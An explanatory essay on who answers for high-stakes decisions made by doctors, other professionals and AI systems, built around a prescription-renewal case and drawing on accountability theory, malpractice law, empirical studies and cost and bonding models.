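# Accountability for high-stakes decisions made by people and by AI systems

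## What it means to answer for a decision

A person or organisation is accountable when it must explain its conduct to a body that can judge that conduct and impose consequences. Most societies demand this of people whose decisions can ruin or save a life. A surgeon who operates on the wrong knee may have to face a medical regulator and a court, and a minister who ignores a warning may have to face parliament. AI systems now advise on many such decisions and make some without human approval, but no regulator can call software to a hearing or strike it off a register. Someone else has to answer for these decisions, and working out who requires separating several ideas that people usually describe with the one word "responsible".

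A responsibility-bearing decision is a high-stakes decision that others expect someone to answer for afterwards. How difficult the decision is matters little. A doctor can approve a repeat prescription in five seconds and have to defend it two years later, because it may affect the patient and others expect an explanation if things go wrong. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 applies a similar test in data protection law. Under the Act, a decision about a person is "significant" if it produces a legal effect for that person or "a similarly significant effect". The latter phrase is unclear in borderline cases, and the Act gives ministers the power to settle by regulation which kinds of decision it covers.

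Suppose a woman has a repeat prescription for a tablet she takes every day for high blood pressure. The drug tends to raise the potassium in her blood, which did no harm while her kidneys cleared the excess. Last week a blood test showed that her kidneys are failing, and the result is in her medical record. Today her prescription is due for renewal and is renewed. Ten days later she collapses with a disturbed heart rhythm and never fully recovers.

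### An actor, a forum and consequences

The most widely used description of what being held to account involves comes from the study of government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) complained that the word "accountability" had become like "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and traced it back to bookkeeping. In 1085 William I required the property holders of England to give a count of what they owned. Now the authorities must account to citizens instead, but accountability is still, at its core, one party giving an account to another.

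Bovens calls the party who gives the account the actor, which may be one official or a whole agency. The party who receives it is the forum, which may be a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist. Forums such as courts and professional associations hold people to account without employing them. The doctor who renewed the prescription might face an inquiry at her own hospital, a medical regulator and a civil court, and each would ask her about something slightly different.

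The actor must be obliged to come forward, either by a formal rule or by an informal expectation. Giving an account then usually has three stages. First, the actor tells the forum what it did and, after a failure, explains and justifies its conduct. The forum then asks questions and can challenge both the information and the conduct. Finally, the forum passes judgement.

Some scholars count reporting, justifying and debating as accountability already. Bovens sides with those who also require that the actor may face consequences, because without that possibility the actor is only supplying information. The consequences need not follow in every case, and they need not be punishments. He avoids the word "sanction" because many ombudsmen obtain redress for people without any formal power to punish, and because a forum can also reward. Fines, disciplinary measures and bad publicity all count.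 When the former European commissioner Edith Cresson faced allegations of nepotism, the publicity destroyed her public standing and her career.

This definition excludes much that passes for accountability. Transparency is not enough, because a published document may never reach anyone with the power to ask about it. A company that publishes test results for its prescribing software has not yet accounted for what happened to this woman. Consulting people beforehand is not enough either, because an account comes after the decision. Bovens was writing about European officials, though, and his definition covers only whether an accountability relation exists. He treats how well that relation works as a separate question, and a regulator that meets every part of the definition may still be slow or timid.

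### Four senses of "responsible"

Saying that an actor must face a forum leaves open who the actor should be. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart told a story in 1968 to show how many meanings "responsible" can have. Deborah Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* reprints it. A sea captain is responsible for the safety of his passengers. He gets drunk every night of the voyage and is responsible for the loss of the ship with all aboard. Doctors judge him sane, and so responsible for his actions. He says the winter storms were responsible, but the courts find him responsible for criminal negligence and for the loss of life and property.

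Hart used the story to distinguish four senses of responsibility, which are role, cause, liability and capacity (the mental ability to understand and control what one does). Later writers often treat capacity as a precondition and count moral responsibility as a separate sense, as *Responsibility* (Tognazzini, 2013) does. This gives the following four senses.

- Role responsibility is the set of duties that come with a position, such as a prescriber's duty to check that a drug is still safe.
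- Causal responsibility is having helped to bring something about. Storms can have it as well as people.
- Legal responsibility, or liability, is a duty in law to pay or be punished for harm.
- Moral responsibility is being someone whom others can fairly blame or praise for what happened.

In the captain's case, all four senses of responsibility apply to one man, so the ambiguity does little harm. They did not all apply to one party in Arizona in 2018, when an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) uses the case to show how unevenly responsibility can fall. The safety driver's role was to step in, and she failed to. But the company had also not built enough protection into the vehicle, so the causes of the death extended well beyond her. Prosecutors did not charge the company, and only the driver,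 who pleaded guilty to endangerment, was held criminally liable. Porter and colleagues accept that she was negligent, but they object that the legal outcome did not reflect how widely the causes were spread or, in their view, the fault.

Knowing who caused a harm is a poor guide to who is at fault, because harms have so many causes. Porter and colleagues recommend counting something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the harm. In the prescription case, that set might include the failing kidneys, the renewal, the unread result and the lack of an alarm in the software. The doctor and whoever left out the alarm would then both count as causes. Accident investigators know that people quickly treat such a finding as an accusation, and guidance from NHS England advises investigators not to use the word "cause" at all. Porter and colleagues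 think this worry is exaggerated, because causing a harm is only one of the conditions for blame or liability.

A person or company can also be liable without being at fault. A manufacturer may have to pay for harm caused by a defective product even if, in Johnson's example, it did everything possible to make the product safe. An employer may have to pay for an employee's wrongs. These rules give the injured person someone to claim from without a finding that the payer behaved badly.

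AI systems fit only part of this scheme. Porter and colleagues accept that a system can be a cause and can have tasks, but they assign it no duties, liability or blame. No legal system recognises AI systems as persons, and in the paper's account a system cannot choose to act differently. They start from this assumption and present it as the prevailing view among lawyers and philosophers.

### Control and knowledge

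Philosophers usually hold that people are to blame only if they had control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, illustrates both conditions with a guest who knocks over his host's Ming vase. If a child charged into him and made him stumble, he lacked control. If someone had just put the vase behind the door he was opening, he didn't know it was there and had no reason to. In both cases he helped to break the vase but is not to blame. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, finds the same two conditions at the centre of Hart's work, where they appear as the capacities to understand what matters and to control one's own behaviour. Lacey traces the idea back at least to Aristotle.

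The prescribing doctor had control, since she could have refused the renewal. It is harder to judge whether she knew enough to answer for the decision. If she never opened the kidney result, she did not know that the drug had become dangerous, but her ignorance may itself be her fault. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) describes a man named John who presses what he thinks is a light switch and starts a treadmill on which a woman is standing. She breaks her arm. If John threw away the instruction booklet unread, or walked past a warning sign, most philosophers would say his ignorance does not excuse him.

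Some philosophers, including Michael Zimmerman, argue that this reply proves less than it seems to. If blame requires awareness, the doctor is to blame for her ignorance only if she knowingly did wrong earlier, say by skipping a check she knew she should make. If she skipped it out of habit, without thinking, we would have to ask how she acquired the habit, and we might never find a point at which she knowingly did wrong. Careless people would then escape blame far more often than most people suppose. Critics answer with cases like that of a babysitter who forgets about an infant's allergy and serves the wrong food. Most people would blame the babysitter despite the babysitter's being unaware of the danger.

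As Greenberg explains in *What Does It Say About Me*, Hart's own account bases negligence on a person's capacity to do what the law requires. This avoids the regress. On that account, a doctor who could have opened the result but did not would be at fault, whatever she was thinking. Courts do much the same when they compare a defendant with a reasonable person doing the same job. The capacity view has prevailed in practice, although the philosophical dispute continues.

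A person can owe an explanation before anyone has decided whether they are to blame. Duff imagines someone who comes home to a damaged car and a neighbour who admits to having driven into it. The owner should not condemn him at once, since he may have swerved to avoid a child, or his well-maintained steering may have failed. But the owner can insist on hearing the reason, and would be right to resent a shrug. Duff calls this answerability, which means that others can rightly ask a person for the reasons behind an act. The person is liable to blame only if the answer is inadequate. Some criminal statutes work similarly. A British shopkeeper who sells unsafe food commits an offence unless she proves that she took all reasonable precautions, so she must answer for the sale before anyone has shown that she was careless.

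### Three ways to renew a prescription

So far a doctor has made the decision alone. She could also make it after seeing an AI system's recommendation (an AI-assisted decision), or the renewal could take effect without a person approving that case (an autonomous AI decision). The American Medical Association's *Appendix S* (2025), which accompanies its codes for medical services, classifies software in a similar way. "Augmentative" software produces output that a physician or another qualified professional must interpret, while "autonomous" software draws clinical conclusions with no such professional involved at the time. In May 2026 the responsible panel accepted revisions to make the categories more distinct, according to the association's page on *CPT Appendix S*.

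The boundary between advice and decision is blurred in practice because a person can be present and contribute nothing. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 classes a decision as solely automated unless a person played a meaningful part in it. For the intelligence services, the Act sets a looser test, under which a decision is not solely automated if a person has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. If a clerk could intervene but never does, the resulting decisions would not count as solely automated under the looser test, but might well under the general one.

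Such clerks appear to be common. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, gathered evidence from more than 30 employers about automated hiring. Its *Recruitment rewired* (2026) concluded that many employers who automate recruitment are probably relying on solely automated decisions. The law firm Kingsley Napley noted that many had believed a human was involved, but that a decision is still solely automated if a person merely rubber-stamps the output. The employers volunteered and the regulator did not audit them, so the finding gives no reliable rate, but it does show that an organisation can misdescribe how it makes decisions in good faith.

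We can apply each arrangement to the woman's renewal. If the doctor decides alone, she can explain that she renewed the drug because the blood pressure was steady, and that the clinic was full and she did not open the laboratory result. Her account may be self-serving, but a forum can test it. The doctor could have prevented the harm, and perhaps the laboratory could have too, by phoning her about such an alarming result. It remains to be decided whether she, her insurer or the hospital that employs her should pay compensation.

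Suppose instead that software reads the record and recommends renewal, and the doctor signs off, meaning she formally approves the recommendation. She can explain why she trusted the software, but she may not be able to explain why it recommended this drug for this patient. Perhaps nobody at the developer, the organisation that built the software, can either. She could still have opened the kidney result. But the hospital, as the deployer (the organisation that put the software to use), may have given her forty renewals to approve in an hour, and the developer may have built a screen that left the result out. A court would have to decide how to divide liability for the loss among the doctor, the hospital and the developer.

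In the last arrangement, the software renews the prescription overnight and the pharmacy fills it, much as a pilot scheme in the US state of Utah allows for some drugs. Nobody looked at the woman's case. Hospital managers can explain why they bought the system and engineers can explain how they tested it, but that may not explain why her prescription was renewed. The people who could have prevented the harm made their choices months earlier, knowing at most that some renewals would go wrong, not that hers would. They may not have had enough control or knowledge to deserve blame. This is the problem behind what the philosopher Andreas Matthias called the "responsibility gap" in 2004. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, summarises his argument. The hospital and the developer may have agreed in their contract which of them bears such losses,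 but the woman is not a party to that contract, so it is unclear whom she would sue and what she would have to prove.

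## How trained professionals are made answerable

If the doctor made the decision alone, the woman is much surer whom to pursue. Medicine has elaborate procedures for holding doctors accountable for their decisions, and the first apply years before a doctor can harm anyone.

### The licence and the standard of care

In the United States, a future doctor must graduate from medical school, pass a national examination in several stages and train under supervision before a state medical board will license her to practise independently. The examinations keep out people who don't know enough medicine. The licence also ties each prescription to a named person on a public register. The board can take the licence away, which she has good reason to fear after spending years earning it.

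A licensed doctor must meet the standard of care, which is the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent member of the profession. It does not require the skill of the best specialists, so a doctor can make a wrong diagnosis or lose a patient and still meet it. Judges rarely know what competent prescribers do, so both sides call doctors as expert witnesses. English courts ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion would have supported the defendant's actions, although a judge may reject that opinion if it is illogical. In the woman's case, the experts would probably say that a prescriber should check recent kidney and potassium results before renewing this drug.

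### Complaints and hearings

An injured patient can start with a complaint, which doesn't require a lawyer. *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims* lists the doctor, the doctor's employer and the medical regulator as the usual recipients. If the patient writes to the regulator, its staff can obtain the records and ask the doctor to respond. Regulators close most complaints without a hearing. In the more serious cases, a panel hears evidence and questions the doctor. It can then restrict the doctor's practice, suspend them or strike them off the register.

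In Britain, the panel has to decide whether the doctor is fit to practise now. If she has since changed how she handles laboratory results, that counts in her favour. This is a sensible way to protect future patients, but it may not satisfy the woman, who also gets no money from the hearing.

### What the patient has to prove

A patient seeking compensation needs a negligence claim. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) lists the four elements an American patient must prove: duty, breach, causation and damage. English law requires much the same.

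Duty is usually the easy part. The doctor took the woman on as a patient, so she owed her proper care.

Breach means the doctor fell below the standard of care. The doctor's lawyers might call an expert to say that many competent doctors renew a long-standing prescription without opening every new result. The woman's expert would reply that this drug is known to raise potassium and that the result was in the record. The doctor can say that her clinic was full that day, but a court is unlikely to accept this as an excuse.

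Causation is often harder to prove. The woman's kidneys were already failing, and failing kidneys can raise potassium on their own. The court has to ask what would have happened if the doctor had stopped the tablets. If it finds a 40% chance that she would have collapsed anyway, she wins on this point, because the renewal more likely than not caused her collapse. If the chance is 60%, an English court would award her nothing, however careless the doctor had been. Some American states would award her partial damages for the lost chance of avoiding the collapse.

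Finally, the patient must have suffered damage that a court can compensate. The woman never fully recovered, so she can claim for her medical costs, lost earnings and pain. If a pharmacist had spotted the problem and refused to dispense the tablets, the doctor would have been just as careless, but the woman would have had no claim because she would not have been harmed.

### Insurance and criminal charges

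The doctor will probably not pay the compensation herself, because most American doctors carry malpractice insurance, which normally covers both the defence and any award. Premiums depend mainly on a doctor's specialty and location and only weakly on her own record, so one successful claim may cost her little money. But Courtemanche and Garuccio point out that insurance can't cover the stress, the harm to her reputation or the time she loses to the case.

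In data from 2016 to 2022 that Courtemanche and Garuccio cite, 31% of American physicians had ever been sued for malpractice, and more than 70% of the suits ended without a payment. According to *Burnout, PTSD, and Medical Error*, 99% of doctors in high-risk fields and up to 75% of those in low-risk fields face at least one malpractice claim by age 65. These figures are higher partly because many claims never become lawsuits and partly because they cover nearly a whole career.

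Prosecutors become involved only in extreme cases. In 1994 the House of Lords, then the highest court in the UK, upheld the manslaughter conviction of John Adomako, an anaesthetist. During an eye operation, he failed to notice that the tube carrying oxygen to his patient had come loose, and the patient died. Under the test the court approved, the jury must decide whether the negligence was so bad that it amounted to a crime. Insurance usually covers damages, but a convicted doctor must serve any prison sentence personally. The prescribing doctor could not face a manslaughter charge, because her patient survived.

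### Pilots and judges

Airline pilots need licences, which they can lose for recklessness, and must pass regular medical checks and simulator tests. But aviation authorities also want pilots to report mistakes that hurt nobody, and pilots won't do that if they expect punishment.

American pilots can send confidential reports to NASA, the space agency, which has no power to discipline them. Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and climbs to the wrong altitude. If she reports it within ten days, NASA removes her name before adding the report to a public database. If the aviation regulator learns of the error in some other way, it will generally not fine her or suspend her licence, provided the mistake was inadvertent. The protection doesn't extend to accidents or crimes. The regulator gives up some power to punish and in return learns about hazards before they kill anyone. This may work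 better for pilots than it would in other professions, since pilots are normally aboard the aircraft they endanger and need less outside pressure to be careful.

Italy's 2017 law on medical liability brings some of this thinking into medicine. *The Impact on Healthcare Workers of Italian Law n. 24/2017* explains that the law's first article treats safety as a task for the whole organisation as well as the individual clinician. On this view, an investigator in the woman's case would ask why the clinic's system let a doctor renew the drug without seeing the result.

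Judges have much stronger protection from lawsuits. In 1971 an Indiana judge, Harold Stump, approved a mother's request to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilised. He held no hearing and appointed nobody to speak for the girl, who was told she was having her appendix out. She learned the truth after she married and could not conceive, and she sued. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled that she could not recover damages from Stump, because approving the request was a judicial act, and judges are immune for such acts even when they make grave errors.

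The usual defence of this rule is that almost every case leaves a loser with a motive to sue the judge, and a judge who feared such suits might favour whichever side seemed more likely to bring one. Instead of facing lawsuits, judges usually have to give reasons for their important rulings, and a higher court can examine those reasons and overturn the result. The judge faces no penalty from an appeal beyond some embarrassment. An appeal also helps only if someone can bring it in time, and the girl in Indiana did not know there was a ruling to appeal. Judges can still lose office for misconduct or go to prison for taking bribes.

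### How few injuries lead to claims

Most careless doctors never have to go through the profession's accountability procedures, even though those procedures look thorough. The best-known evidence is the Harvard Medical Practice Study, which reviewed New York hospital records from 1984 and estimated that patients made claims after fewer than 2% of negligent injuries.

New York had unusually many lawyers and lawsuits, so the result might not have held elsewhere. Studdert, Thomas and colleagues (2000), in *Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado*, repeated the study in two less litigious states. Nurses screened 14,700 hospital records from 1992, and doctors then judged whether medical care had injured the patient and whether it had fallen below the expected standard. They found 161 negligent injuries. The researchers then searched insurers' files for claims by the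 same patients, including demands for compensation that never reached a court.

Of the patients injured by negligence, 97% made no claim, so most of the negligent doctors never faced one. Patients in the whole sample made 18 claims. The reviewers found negligence in only four of them, and in ten they found no injury from medical care at all.

The second half of that finding is less certain because it rests on only 18 claims. Two other studies that Studdert and colleagues cite started from claims instead of injuries. Reviewers judged 62% of the claims against doctors at a New Jersey insurer to be defensible, and researchers at one large hospital found no negligence in 42% of claims. The share of unfounded claims seems to vary widely. The shortage of claims from patients injured by negligence is much better established. It appeared in both New York and the mountain states, and an earlier comparison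 in California also found far more negligent injuries than claims. Hospital records can also miss negligence that went unrecorded or happened in an outpatient clinic, so a review like this might have overlooked the woman's prescription. All of these data are more than thirty years old.

Age and income partly determine who claims. In Colorado, patients who suffered negligent injuries and did not claim were 60 years old on average, while those who claimed were 41. Being 75 or older raised the odds of not claiming about sevenfold compared with younger adults, though the estimate is imprecise. Studdert and colleagues suggest that how lawyers are paid explains part of this. An American malpractice lawyer usually takes a share of the award, much of which is typically for lost earnings. If the woman with the prescription is 80 and retired, she may struggle to find a lawyer.

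Weak malpractice claims often fail later. The Center for Justice & Democracy, an advocacy group that defends the right to sue, cites research showing that doctors win 80 to 90% of the malpractice cases that reach a jury verdict. Insurers have an incentive to settle the strongest claims first, so this figure is a poor guide to claims in general. Doctors who win still spend months waiting for the verdict.

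### Whether liability improves care

A malpractice system that catches few careless doctors might still make other doctors more careful. Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, looked for evidence of this in 37 studies, most of them of hospital care. The studies compared places, periods or doctors with different risks of being sued to see whether patients did better where the risk was higher.

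Most studies found no link between liability risk and the quality of care. Of 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link and five found limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable admissions found a link. Results were more mixed in obstetrics, where nine studies found no link and seven found limited evidence of one, and for other measures such as patient satisfaction, where seven found no link and five found one in some of their analyses.

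*Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial in the same journal, warned that the method may have hidden real effects. Mello and colleagues had grouped studies of subtle changes in state law with studies of claims and premiums. Doctors often have only a vague idea of their state's law, so they may not notice a small change in it. If so, studies of such changes would show no effect, even if doctors would have responded to a threat they noticed.

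Later research has not settled the matter. Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed more than 100 findings on state reforms that limit malpractice suits, with funding from the Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members have an interest in the answer. They concluded that caps on damages for pain and suffering reduce the risk of being sued without generally making care worse. But they acknowledged that a study may find no effect because its estimates are too imprecise to detect one.

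*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that hospitals had more preventable injuries after states introduced such caps. According to Courtemanche and Garuccio, the same study found no detectable change in deaths. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on mortality, the outcome in many of the studies Mello and colleagues reviewed. Most hospital deaths have causes other than carelessness, so a modest decline in care could injure more patients without visibly changing the death rate.

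A cap on damages limits how much a patient can win, but the doctor still has to defend herself. In the US military, doctors treating active-duty patients on a base are immune from malpractice suits. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that this immunity reduced diagnostic procedures and spending on inpatient care. A separate study of births found no detectable effect on the health of mothers and babies. The threat of a lawsuit seems to have made doctors do more without clearly improving results for patients. However, military doctors still have superiors and licences, so these studies don't show what would happen without any accountability.

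Changing what the law demands of doctors may matter more than changing what they or their insurers pay. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, found evidence that treatment improved when states began to hold doctors to higher clinical standards. Courtemanche and Garuccio add that the gains came in areas where care had been poor. Frakes and Jena found no sign that care got worse after states capped damages. One possible explanation is that doctors can learn from a higher standard what to do differently, whereas a cap only changes the cost of a bad outcome.

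### Expecting to justify a decision

Psychologists have directly tested how people think when they expect to have to explain themselves, which studies of lawsuits can't isolate. They usually tell some participants in an experiment that they will have to justify their judgements afterwards.

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed this research and concluded that accountability makes people more self-critical only under fairly narrow conditions. People must learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. They must also believe that the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and about how they reached their opinion. Under these conditions, people tend to look for flaws in their own reasoning before anyone else can.

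Without these conditions, people tend to say what they know the audience wants to hear, or to defend what they did if they have already committed themselves. Tetlock told Beck (2017) that in most organisations the people at the bottom answer to the people at the top, and a junior doctor usually knows what her consultant thinks. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, list experiments in which people under pressure to justify themselves sometimes persisted with failing investments, gave weight to nearly irrelevant information or avoided risk too readily.

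A malpractice claim meets few of the conditions under which, according to Lerner and Tetlock, accountability helps. The claim arrives long after the doctor made her decision, when she has every reason to defend it. Questions that she knows a colleague will ask the next morning, such as why she renewed a drug, come much closer to meeting those conditions and cost far less than a trial.

Doctors who have faced a claim often become more cautious. *Burnout, PTSD, and Medical Error* cites a survey of 282 physicians with recent claims, of whom 36% said they now ordered more tests. About a fifth said they avoided certain patients, and a similar share avoided certain procedures. These figures are self-reported, and some of the extra tests may have been worth doing. Doctors and economists call such caution "defensive medicine" when it is meant to protect the doctor rather than help the patient.

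Tetlock and Mellers explain how accountability can produce such behaviour without improving anyone's judgement. Their example is an intelligence analyst who must say whether a country is secretly building nuclear weapons. Some evidence fits both an innocent country and a guilty one, and pressure cannot help the analyst tell them apart. It can only change which mistake the analyst prefers to risk. Similarly, a doctor who sees a patient with ambiguous chest pain will order more scans if she expects a lawsuit over a missed blood clot but no complaint about a needless scan. She will miss fewer clots and scan more patients who don't have one, but she will be no better at telling the two groups apart.

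### Answering for the process or for the outcome

Professionals may have to justify how they reached a decision, regardless of the result (process accountability), or answer only for the result (outcome accountability). Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, found that most experiments favoured process accountability. People who expected to explain their methods searched for information more thoroughly, made better-calibrated probability estimates and were less inclined to stick with a failing course of action. Psychologists suggest that answering for results adds stress without showing people how to do better.

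Patil and colleagues doubt that these results carry over to real workplaces. In most of the experiments, participants did not know which methods their evaluators approved of, so they had to think carefully about what they could defend. Hospital staff usually know which procedures their managers want, so they may learn to follow the checklist and record that they did, even when it doesn't fit the patient. The experimenters may also have treated the process group with more respect, since they often invited those participants to explain themselves in an interview but offered the outcome group only a bonus for good results.

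The advantage of process accountability also seems to depend on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three studies in which people weighed several cues to reach a judgement. Answering for the process helped when they could consider each cue separately, but not when the meaning of one cue depended on the others.

*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) pooled nine experiments with 1,080 participants and found no significant overall difference in performance between people held accountable for their process and people held accountable for their outcomes. Process accountability led to better performance on simple tasks by almost one standard deviation, which is a large effect. Outcome accountability led to better performance on complex tasks by about half a standard deviation. Only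 three of the experiments used simple tasks, and results varied widely among experiments of each type. Most participants were undergraduates in a laboratory, so the findings are at best a rough guide to how experienced doctors would perform.

If they do apply, a doctor should answer for her process in simple tasks such as checking a blood test before renewing a prescription. Negligence law appears to require this, since a court asks what a competent doctor would have done as well as whether the patient was harmed. But a patient can bring a claim only after being harmed, so a doctor who never opens laboratory results may renew hundreds of prescriptions before a patient collapses and a court can examine how she decides.

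## What training costs, and what it secures

If malpractice claims reach so few careless doctors, the fear of losing a licence that took at least eleven years after school to earn may do more to keep the rest careful. An AI model is also expensive to train, but its developer can use it for millions of decisions, whereas each new doctor needs training from the beginning. This can make software much cheaper per decision, and it also means that the software has no career to lose.

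### Training a doctor, a pilot and an AI model

An American doctor normally spends four years at university, four at medical school and at least three in residency, which is supervised hospital training. The median cost of four years of medical school, including living expenses, is $297,745 at a public school and $408,150 at a private one, according to Northwestern University, which uses 2025–26 figures from the Association of American Medical Colleges.

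The cost of residency is harder to measure, because residents treat patients while they learn. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, helps hospitals cover it. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Residency programs*, Medicare based its payments in 2021 on an average of about $126,000 per resident, which officials calculate by adjusting hospitals' 1984 costs for inflation. The Congressional Research Service lists a higher estimate of $199,000 to $387,000 for each military trainee in 2018. Even with the lower figure, a public medical school and three years of residency together cost roughly $700,000. This total leaves out university and the wages the doctor could have earned meanwhile, but it also doesn't subtract the value of the care she gave as a resident.

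Training costs less for pilots. Most need 1,500 hours of flying before they can work for a US airline, although military pilots and some graduates need fewer. Flight schools commonly charge more than $100,000 for the necessary licences, and new pilots then usually spend a year or two building hours in paid work, such as teaching others to fly.

The most expensive AI training run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as the most expensive run in 2023, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses data up to July 2026. Developers spend far more on working out what to train. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, only about $500 million of it on the final training runs for its released models. Spending has since grown quickly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models,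 spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, though this includes running models for customers.

Someone also has to test the model for each clinical use. Developers rarely publish what this costs, but it can take a lot of work. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues needed 13 doctors, about 5,000 examinations and more than three and a half years to learn how one AI tool affected doctors' performance in colonoscopy (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026).

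### The cost of one renewal

Suppose a large group of hospitals has 10 million prescriptions to renew before the developer replaces its current model. The training costs come from the estimates above, and the other numbers are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

- A doctor works 70,000 hours over 35 years, so her $700,000 of training costs $10 per hour worked. Her pay is $150 an hour, and a careful renewal takes her six minutes.
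- The model's final training run cost $500 million. It has many other uses, so renewals bear only 1% of this, or $5 million. Validating it for renewals costs another $20 million, and running it costs 50 cents per case.
- Monitoring, such as auditing a sample of decisions, costs 50 cents per renewal for a doctor working alone and $1 when software is involved.
- One renewal in 100,000 causes serious harm under every arrangement, and fair compensation averages $300,000.

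| Cost per renewal | Doctor alone | Software, with a doctor signing off 40 an hour | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's training | $1.00 | $0.25 | – |
| Doctor's time | $15.00 | $3.75 | – |
| Model training and validation | – | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| Running the model | – | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Monitoring | $0.50 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Expected compensation | $3.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Total | $19.50 | $11.00 | $7.00 |

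The doctor's training matters less here than her time, which costs fifteen times as much. The table also includes some of the training cost twice, because part of her pay rewards her for having trained.

The model's cost per case depends almost entirely on the number of renewals. If the hospitals had only 100,000 renewals, training and validating the model would cost $250 per case. Software alone becomes cheaper than the doctor at about 1.7 million renewals, or at about 35 million if renewals have to cover the whole training run. Developers also replace their models often. Hospitals that validated each new version from scratch would pay the $20 million again each time, whereas a doctor needs refresher courses but doesn't have to repeat medical school.

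Human review is cheap only if it is quick. At forty renewals an hour, the doctor has 90 seconds for each. If she took the full six minutes, the total would rise to $23, more than the hospitals would pay without any software. They save money only if she finishes in less than about four minutes and 40 seconds, which means checking less than she would when deciding alone. This may be reasonable if the software has gathered the relevant results for her, but she has less time to notice if it has left one out.

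The compensation row includes payment for every injured patient, but most are never paid. Suppose the software harmed patients five times as often as the doctor. Fair compensation would then cost $15 per renewal, bringing the software's total to $19, almost as much as the doctor's. But in the Utah and Colorado study, only 3% of patients injured by negligence made a claim. If the same share claimed here, and all of them won, the hospitals would pay about $4.45 per renewal with the software and $16.59 with the doctor. The software would be much cheaper for the hospitals despite harming more patients, because injured patients would bear most of the cost of their injuries.

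### A career as a bond

In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler asked how a city can stop police officers from taking bribes when it catches few of those who do. They proposed paying officers more than they could earn elsewhere and dismissing any who were caught. In return for the higher pay, recruits would post a bond when they joined and get it back on retirement if they had not been dismissed.

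The same reasoning applies to anyone with a valuable career. Misconduct does not pay if

G < p × V

where G is the gain from misconduct, p is the chance of being caught and losing the career, and V is the value of the career at risk.

Suppose a doctor earns $120,000 a year more than she could without her licence and has 20 years left to work. Discounted at 5% a year, that extra income is worth about $1.5 million today. A dealer offers her $20,000 for a batch of improper opioid prescriptions. If she has a 2% chance of being caught and struck off, her expected loss is $30,000, so she would refuse if she cared only about money. If the chance is 1%, her expected loss is $15,000 and she would accept. A profession can therefore deter misconduct even if it rarely catches anyone, provided its members have enough to lose.

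The bond shrinks as retirement approaches. With two years left, the doctor's extra income is worth only about $223,000, so a 2% chance of losing it is an expected loss of less than $4,500. Becker and Stigler's returnable bond solves this problem by giving officers something to lose until their last day. A pension that a dishonest doctor would forfeit could do the same. If her pension were worth $1 million, her expected loss would rise to about $24,500, and the bribe would again be too small to cover it.

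A doctor's bond is the future income she would lose with her licence, since the money she spent on medical school is gone either way. Her debts make losing that income more frightening because she would still have to repay them. The median debt of the class of 2024 was $205,000, according to the AAMC's *You Can Afford Medical School*.

Bonding is much less effective against carelessness. Suppose a doctor saves a minute, worth $2.50, by not opening a blood result. If skipping it adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm, and 1 in 100 such harms leads to a doctor losing her licence, she has a one in a million chance of losing $1.5 million. Her expected loss is $1.50, less than the minute is worth. Many doctors open the result anyway, because they care about their patients and because years of supervised practice have made it a habit. Training may protect patients more through such habits than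 by putting doctors' income at risk.

### What a developer stands to lose

Software has no income to lose, so only the people and companies behind it can have a stake. A large developer has a great deal at stake. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 as $16.286 billion. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that the company's stock market filing listed the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks to its business.

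Under Becker and Stigler's condition, the risk of losing revenue on this scale could sometimes deter misconduct as the risk of losing a career does. Suppose a developer of this size supplied the renewal software and was responsible for monitoring it, but secretly stopped monitoring. If monitoring cost $1 per renewal, the developer would save $10 million over 10 million renewals. With the same 2% chance of being caught as the corrupt doctor, it would be deterred only if it expected to lose more than $500 million when caught. That is about 3% of Anthropic's revenue for those six months, and a scandal could plausibly cost a company that much. A developer may also be easier to catch, because a fault repeated across millions of renewals leaves more evidence than one doctor's bad habit.

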